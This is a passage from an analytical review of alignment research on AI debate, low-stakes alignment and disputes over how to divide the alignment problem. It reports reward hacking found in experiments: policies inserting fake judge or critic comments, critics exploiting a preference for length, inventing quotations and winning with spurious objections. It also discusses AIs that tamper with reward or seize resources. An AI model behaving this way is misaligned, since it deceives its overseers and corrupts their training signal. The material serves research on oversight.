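The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero. A larger gap in problem-solving doesn't guarantee a benefit, since the gap is wider in the last row than in the third. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judge also checked much less itself once there was a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

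Where debate helped, it mostly did so by making judges 7 to 10 points less likely to approve wrong answers. That is the more valuable kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it.

If the explanation is right, a wider gap in ability could both help and hinder the judge. A much more capable critic will more easily find errors that the judge misses, but the judge will find the critic's claims harder to check. In the hidden-text experiments, the quotation software did some of that checking for the judge.

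### Judges who already have an opinion

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) relaxes the assumption that judges start neutral. Its 507 human participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text and no special access to the truth. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

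Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single adviser barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). That is a large gain for a few hundred words of argument, but the final accuracy is still not far above chance, and a supervisor with that accuracy would be a very noisy source of rewards. The 57.6% isn't directly comparable with Khan and colleagues' 88%, because the questions were different and about half of these judges started with a false belief.

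The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim after the debate, to test whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their own significance test gives *p* = 1.0, so the change could easily be due to chance.

The effect of debate on language model judges depended on the model. When judges were assigned no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop fell just short of significance. Combining several human judges' votes by weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining judges significantly helped the models. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges were more likely to give in when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite was true in mixed panels.

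### Debaters trained to win

Training is a much stronger form of optimization than picking the best of 16 drafts. Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report success. They trained a small Llama model to debate itself about stories the judge could not see, and rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to imitate human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the training never used the right answers. Training advisers to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

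The hidden-text result still held after training, at least at this scale. But Arnesen and colleagues included a stronger comparison, in which the judge reads speeches by two advisers who argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so reading both sides seems to have mattered more than letting them reply to each other.

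Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds of debate didn't make judges more accurate, and Elasky et al. removed the rebuttals and saw no measurable change. In the theory of debate, each reply narrows the dispute until the judge has to settle only one small step. These results fit that theory poorly, but they don't test the mechanism directly, because the judge reads the whole transcript and rules on the whole question. They do show that a much simpler procedure, an answer followed by one independent critique, gives most of the benefit seen so far.

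*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) took training to math problems, where the judge sees everything. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to write both solutions and critiques, and the smaller Flash Lite served as judge. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when they rewarded right answers directly. The critic thus recovered

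(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the weak judge had cost.

The difference grew as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy declined as the model found ways to fool the judge. It soon inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

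These gains also depended on limiting the length of critiques. Without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The researchers think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their paper also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

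The judge became less accurate when the team weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdict to under 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them even though it could see the solution. Software like Khan and colleagues' would have caught these quotations. Letting the first debater respond restored most of the lost accuracy, so a rebuttal did help in this case.

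### Which of the early results held up

Debate's advantage over a single adviser has held up best across experiments. It appeared with human and model debaters, with and without hidden text, and with judges who started out wrong, though it has ranged from zero to more than 20 points. Debate's advantage over a judge deciding alone has been much less dependable. It was large when only the debaters could read the story, but small, absent or negative for many model judges who could see everything the debaters could.

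The link between persuasiveness and truth is in more doubt. Kenton and colleagues found only a weak link outside QuALITY. In the math experiment, a critic with no length limit became more successful by misleading the judge. Khan and colleagues' finding may hold only when finding better evidence is the debaters' best way to win, which verified quotations and word limits both encourage.

Hiding text from the judge can't reproduce a dispute in which the judge sees the decisive evidence and still doesn't understand it. Suppose two AIs disagree about a long mathematical proof, and the critic correctly identifies a false inequality on page 30. The judge can confirm that the inequality is there, but needs mathematical skill to tell that it is false. If the proposer replies with a confident but incorrect defense, the judge must again choose between two experts without knowing which is right.

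None of these studies put human judges in that position with debaters trained to persuade them. Math is now a practical place to try it, since computers can check many proofs that most people can't follow, so researchers would know which debater was right even if the judges didn't.

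## Low-stakes alignment and the dispute over how to split the problem

Researchers who study one part of alignment have to assume something about the rest, but they can choose what to assume. In 2021 Paul Christiano wanted to study outer alignment without inner alignment, but he found those terms too vague to define a research problem. He instead assumed that the stakes are low, meaning that a few decisions by an AI can't matter much. People then care only about the AI's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

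The low-stakes assumption excludes an AI that seizes resources or corrupts its own training before anybody can react, but it still allows gradual disaster. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. Such a world could still deteriorate step by step if people couldn't understand what their AIs were doing.

### Why retraining is enough when mistakes are cheap

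A system trained in one kind of situation may behave badly in another, as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved. Developers normally have to anticipate the change. If the stakes are low, they can wait for it to happen, accept a few missed coins, then add the new levels to the training data and retrain. They still need a reward that scores the new decisions correctly.

Christiano's target compares the AI with an aligned system over *T* decisions. The number ρ is the most that any one decision can change the expected total value, assuming that every later decision is an aligned one. The number *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, so developers can train on everything up to decision *t* before the AI makes decision *t* + *k*. The AI's total value should fall short of the aligned system's by at most

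*O*(ρ*k*√*T*),

where *O* means "up to a constant factor". Ignoring the constant, suppose ρ = 1 and *k* = 10. The shortfall is at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 after a million. With 1 unit at stake in each decision, that is 10% of the total and then 1%.

The target comes from taking a system that makes every decision well and replacing its decisions with the real AI's, one at a time. Each replacement lowers the value of the outcome by the difference between the two decisions, assuming everything afterward goes well, and these differences add up to the whole shortfall. Limiting such a sum is a standard problem in online learning, where a system learns from a stream of cases as it acts. The usual training method, gradient descent, provably stays within a √*T* limit if the error it is reducing is shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's error isn't.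 Christiano expected a similar limit to hold in practice, partly because any failure to find the best network would hold back aligned and unaligned systems alike. He conceded that developers can't calculate the true value of a decision whose effects take years to appear.

The limit is useful only if ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose the million decisions are worth a million units in total, and a single decision could destroy all of that value. Then ρ is 1,000,000 and the permitted shortfall is 10 billion, which is 10,000 times the total, so an AI that destroyed everything with its first decision would still meet the target.

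One reader's later judgment that current techniques had largely solved the low-stakes version seems premature. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that raters notice, and the training in Wen and colleagues' experiments made wrong answers harder to notice. Another reader had anticipated this difficulty, noting that whoever supplies the training signal has to generalize to new situations, even though the AI no longer has to do so by itself.

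### Assumptions about the world and about the AI

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the proposal for a newsletter, doubted that low-stakes alignment was an especially clean subproblem. He suggested that researchers could instead assume the AI is trying to maximize the true reward function. Christiano replied that this assumption was unclear, because a reward function can extend from the training examples to a new situation in several reasonable ways. Shah suggested a function that assigns a reward to every possible state of the world, and Christiano asked what form those states would take. Christiano was also wary of assuming perfect optimization, since it would let researchers rely on methods that no real system could learn in a reasonable time, such as debates with arbitrarily large trees of arguments.

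The general principle from this exchange is that an assumption about the AI system is easy to exploit unfairly, because the system is the output researchers are supposed to produce, while the environment is an input to the alignment problem. For example, a researcher who assumes that no AI can tamper with its reward could propose a training method that gives the AI every opportunity to tamper, and the method would still look safe under that assumption. Under the low-stakes assumption, Christiano wrote, "if your algorithm introduces high stakes internally then that's your problem".

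Shah accepted the principle and added it to the summary, but he had liked the low-stakes assumption for other reasons. It fit his intuitions about how to divide alignment, and it requires the reward function to work only on the examples the AI trains on, rather than be perfect in advance.

The stakes depend on the AI as well as its environment. Christiano admitted that the value of a decision depends partly on how developers train the AI afterward, so a training method can affect the stakes. A reader wondered whether the low-stakes assumption would lead researchers to favor methods that raise the stakes in the real world. An AI's abilities also affect whether it can do great damage quickly. Still, people can limit what an AI can access without first knowing its goals, which makes this assumption easier to test than most.

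### When one mistake can't be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied online learning without the low-stakes assumption. They point out that the field's usual goal, an average error that shrinks toward zero, assumes that catastrophe is impossible. An AI with a 1% risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps has a low average error, but it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe before the end. To keep the total risk at 1%, it would have to cut the risk per step to about one in a million.

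In their model, the AI tries to maximize its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. It never observes these chances, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Their first result is that, in the worst case, an AI either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The second result is positive. If an AI could learn the mentor's way of deciding in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, then it can also become almost as safe as the mentor here, while asking less and less often. This requires that advice carry over between similar situations. Write μ(*x*, *a*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) for what the mentor would do there. The condition is

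|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

for some constant *L*. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this work for agents whose actions change their environment permanently. The agent follows its ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

The low-stakes guarantee therefore no longer holds without its assumption, but a different guarantee can replace it. The new one requires that the mentor act safely and that dangerous situations not look too much like safe ones. It also assumes that the AI will ask the mentor whenever the algorithm requires it, which a trained network with its own goal might not do.

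For now, developers may do better to look for uses where the stakes really are low, as Buhl and colleagues tried to do with their isolated research AI. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in its 2025 research agenda that retraining during use won't be enough where the stakes are higher. Some failures will remain, and a capable AI might choose where they occur, so the team suggests averaging over many outputs to keep any single answer from being decisive.

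### Why divide the problem at all

Dividing a problem can make it much easier to search for a solution. If a solution has two parts with 1,000 candidates each, testing whole solutions means checking a million combinations. If the parts are independent, they can be tested separately, which takes only 2,000 tests. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* makes this argument but adds that researchers can't choose which parts are independent, because that depends on the problem. The saving also disappears if nobody can recognize a good candidate for one part without seeing the other.

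Christiano made the more modest argument that a researcher who solves an easier subproblem has made progress, and one who gets stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the full problem too, with less idea why. People who insist on solving the whole problem at once tend to reject every idea immediately, because no single idea handles everything. This argument is sound as long as the subproblem is easier than the full problem, and a low-stakes version of alignment must be.

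A later essay in the same spirit recommends dividing the problem by situation instead of by component. Inner and outer alignment are components of one solution and may interact in any given case, whereas a method for low-stakes settings and another for high-stakes settings would together cover every case, even if the methods had nothing in common. Developers would still need to know which kind of setting they were in, and anyone who thinks that merely switching on a sufficiently capable AI is dangerous will deny that any setting with such an AI is low-stakes.

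### The charge that plans assume away the hard parts

Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, thought in 2022 that most of the field was dividing the problem in a way that left out its central difficulty. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalize far beyond its training while its alignment doesn't, which he calls the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire were good enough at producing that result. Once humans could reason abstractly, they didn't adopt having many descendants as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that an AI will learn the same lessons about how to think effectively from many kinds of training, but that nothing comparable pulls it toward any particular goal.

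Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, tests several proposals against this scenario, mostly through imagined conversations that he warns may misrepresent the people in them:

| Plan | How it is supposed to help | What Soares thinks it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI | People can ask the AI whether it is plotting anything | How to make a capable AI care about truth and go on caring |
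| Reading out latent knowledge | A second system reveals deceptive thoughts so that training can remove them | How that system keeps up when the AI invents new concepts |
| AI services | Many narrow systems share the work, and none is dangerous alone | What to do if narrow systems are too weak and the work needs a general one |
| Training on a correct objective | Every training step makes the AI both abler and better | What happens when the AI gains abilities outside training, as humans did from culture |
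| Publishing a good training method | Everyone adopts a method that produces capable, aligned AIs | How to find the method |

Soares describes the second plan as "assuming its way clean out of reality". He doesn't think anyone can yet make a highly capable AI reliably pursue even a simple physical target such as diamonds, and truth is a much harder concept to specify. He predicts "death by problem not assailed" for the field. He thinks better of John Wentworth's search for concepts that any mind would share, because it would address the central problem if it worked, but he doubts that it will. He also endorses interpretability but expects it to play a supporting role.

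A coauthor of the truthful AI proposal replied that it was never meant as a plan for solving alignment. According to the proposal, making AI truthful would run into many of the same difficulties as alignment. The correction is fair, and it suggests that Soares sometimes mistook a conditional result for a complete plan. But someone still has to work on meeting the condition, and Soares complains that hardly anyone does.

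The sharp left turn is itself an assumption. Shah thinks it unlikely and works on the scenarios he does expect. Richard Ngo, another researcher Soares had criticized, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Both also doubt Soares's confidence that the turn would defeat every simple remedy. No one was guiding natural selection to make humans care about leaving descendants, whereas developers can watch for a wrong goal and train against it. Soares expects little further evidence in advance, so he concedes that people who are skeptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. Other researchers therefore have few ways to check his view, though it may still be correct.

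Soares had earlier tried to find common ground with Ryan Greenblatt, whose research followed Christiano's approach. Greenblatt's plan begins by pretending that developers have a perfect objective and a perfect adversary, who can find the inputs on which the AI behaves worst. It then tries to replace both with a readout of what the AI knows. Soares proposed that they could all agree that such plans offer little hope if any of these is true:

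- Gradient descent can't quickly and easily move an early AI's goals close enough to the intended ones.
- Humanity's survival requires using early AIs in high-stakes situations unlike their training, and either the AIs can tell use from training or their critical outputs are easy to distinguish from the rest.
- Early AIs gain significant abilities in new situations by some means other than more gradient descent.

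Greenblatt tentatively accepted the statement, but Christiano didn't. So the two sides disagree both about which assumptions are true and about what would follow from them.

### Concrete failures or recurring bottlenecks

Christiano mainly objected that Soares's argument was too vague to use. ARC already writes down specific ways in which an AI's abilities might go beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or trial and error in a new environment, and asks whether a proposed safety method would still work. Christiano wanted Soares to describe a computation an AI might perform that would defeat the method. He argued that existing proposals fail for more basic reasons, so nobody could have inferred the sharp left turn from a pattern of failures. As a comparison, he described a cryptographer who finds that attackers can intercept messages and improves how people exchange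 keys. A skeptic in this example objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, which may be true but doesn't help the cryptographer.

Wentworth replied that Christiano was assuming that stating the problem concretely isn't the hard part. He argued that researchers who see similar bottlenecks in many different plans should look for what the bottlenecks have in common, even before they can formalize it, and mostly ignore plans that don't address it. He added that working only on failures somebody can describe would produce plans that don't account for failures nobody has thought of.

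Christiano's rule is better for evaluating a particular plan, because researchers don't know what to change when nobody can give an example of the difficulty. But a plan with no known examples of failure isn't necessarily safe, because a capable AI could exploit something researchers missed.

### Whether to start with the hardest part

A related dispute is about which part of the problem to attempt first. Suppose a solution needs three parts, each takes a year to attempt, and the chances of success are 80%, 80% and 10%. A team that stops at the first failure will work for an average of 2.44 years if it leaves the hardest part until last, but 1.18 years if it starts there. The overall chance of success is 6.4% either way, so starting with the hardest part only reduces wasted effort.

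One critic of this advice gave the example of a company that matches parents with childcare. It has to balance supply with demand, check providers' licenses, and show everyone perfectly up-to-date bookings even when their internet connection fails. The last problem is the hardest, and a well-known theorem rules out a complete solution. But connections rarely fail for long and slightly old data usually does little harm, so a company that started with that problem would have wasted its time. The critic would start with the hardest part only if the whole problem is solvable, most of the value depends on that part, and checking approaches to the easier parts takes significant effort.

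The essay's author replied that a childcare company can earn some money with partial solutions, whereas an AI that is 90% aligned might still kill everyone. The order of work therefore depends on whether partial solutions are useful. They are useful in low-stakes settings, where each improvement reduces the average loss, but may not be if a single failure is fatal. Soares's advice makes more sense in the second case.

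Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. A colleague who shared some of Wentworth's concerns thought blanket dismissals were silly and defended work on debate and interpretability. The comparison alone doesn't settle much, since the two sides disagree about which research could lead to a solution.

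Wei Dai argued more specifically in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI with an open problem they understand, but may well allow it if the open problems are obscure. Solving an understandable problem then brings the release forward while the obscure ones remain, so, as in the theory of second best, the work could do more harm than good. One reader objected that competition would push companies to release a system even with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, the open problem wouldn't delay the release, and solving it would be useful. Another pointed out that problems become understandable gradually, and that working on a problem is a good way to make it understandable.

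Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the division between outer and inner alignment, still used it to organize *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models fairly well aligned, which gives some support to people who work on problems they can observe, but he doesn't think this shows that the remaining problem is easy.

### Making one part guarantee what another assumes

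Software engineers have a stricter way to combine conditional results, called assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli developed in the 1980s. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) describes it as a central tool for checking systems made of several components. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behavior that holds if the assumption is met. Engineers can verify the components separately, but they must then show that some other component guarantees each assumption.

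*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The agent guarantees that it will stay within the authorized limit, assuming a policy service supplies valid information about that limit. Verifying the agent doesn't protect the company if the service sends the wrong limit, so somebody has to verify the service as well.

A component technically satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false, no matter what the component does. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract this way. If the assumption holds in only 10% of runs and the component misbehaves in all of those, it still satisfies its contract 90% of the time. An alignment result that assumes a perfect overseer can likewise be correct but useless when the overseer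 is imperfect.

The information that verified components exchange must also have the same meaning in each component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats the interfaces between components as needing verification too. In alignment, if a debate proof assumes that judges are right about every step, an experiment in which they are right about typical steps doesn't establish that assumption, even if the judges are described as "reliable" in both.

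By this standard, Soares's criticism is that many plans assume an AI will stay pointed at its goal as it becomes more capable, and that no other part of the plan guarantees this. That is a legitimate objection even to a correct result. Christiano's demand for detail is also legitimate, because engineers can make an assumption hold only if someone has stated it precisely. The low-stakes assumption does well on this count because it names two quantities, ρ and *k*, that people could try to keep small through security and fast retraining.

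If each of two components has a contract that requires it to be safe only when the other is, both can fail without violating either contract. Debate has this kind of circularity because accurate verdicts and well-trained debaters depend on each other. Engineers can often break such a circle by reasoning one time step at a time. If both components start out safe, and each stays safe for one more step whenever the other has been safe so far, then both stay safe indefinitely.

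ARC's approach to latent knowledge assumes an honest reporter before a single step of training and looks for a way to have one afterward. Soares objects that an AI might learn so much between two training steps that the reporter falls behind. People learn this way within a lifetime, without any change to their genes. Christiano answers that the reporter would have to follow that kind of learning too, and that he has seen no specific reason why it couldn't.

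UK AISI's research agenda comes closest to applying the standard in practice. Like the debate safety case, it divides a safety argument into claims, and it lets one group assume a "factored solution" to a problem that another group is studying. For example, some researchers can look for a method of finding situations where a model would misbehave, while others work on oversight as though they already had one. The team says most of its open questions don't depend on progress on the others, but that the connections between areas are often hard to spot. Both can be true, since groups can finish their work independently and still find that the results don't fit together.

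One of its problems shows how researchers can change an assumption to make it easier to justify. Debate proofs could treat human errors as random, but people make systematic ones. A reader worried that fully accounting for systematic error would become the whole alignment problem. The team instead assumed only that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, and looked for a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that share could reverse the answer. Real judges are more likely to meet this condition, though someone would still have to measure the share when a debater is choosing the questions.
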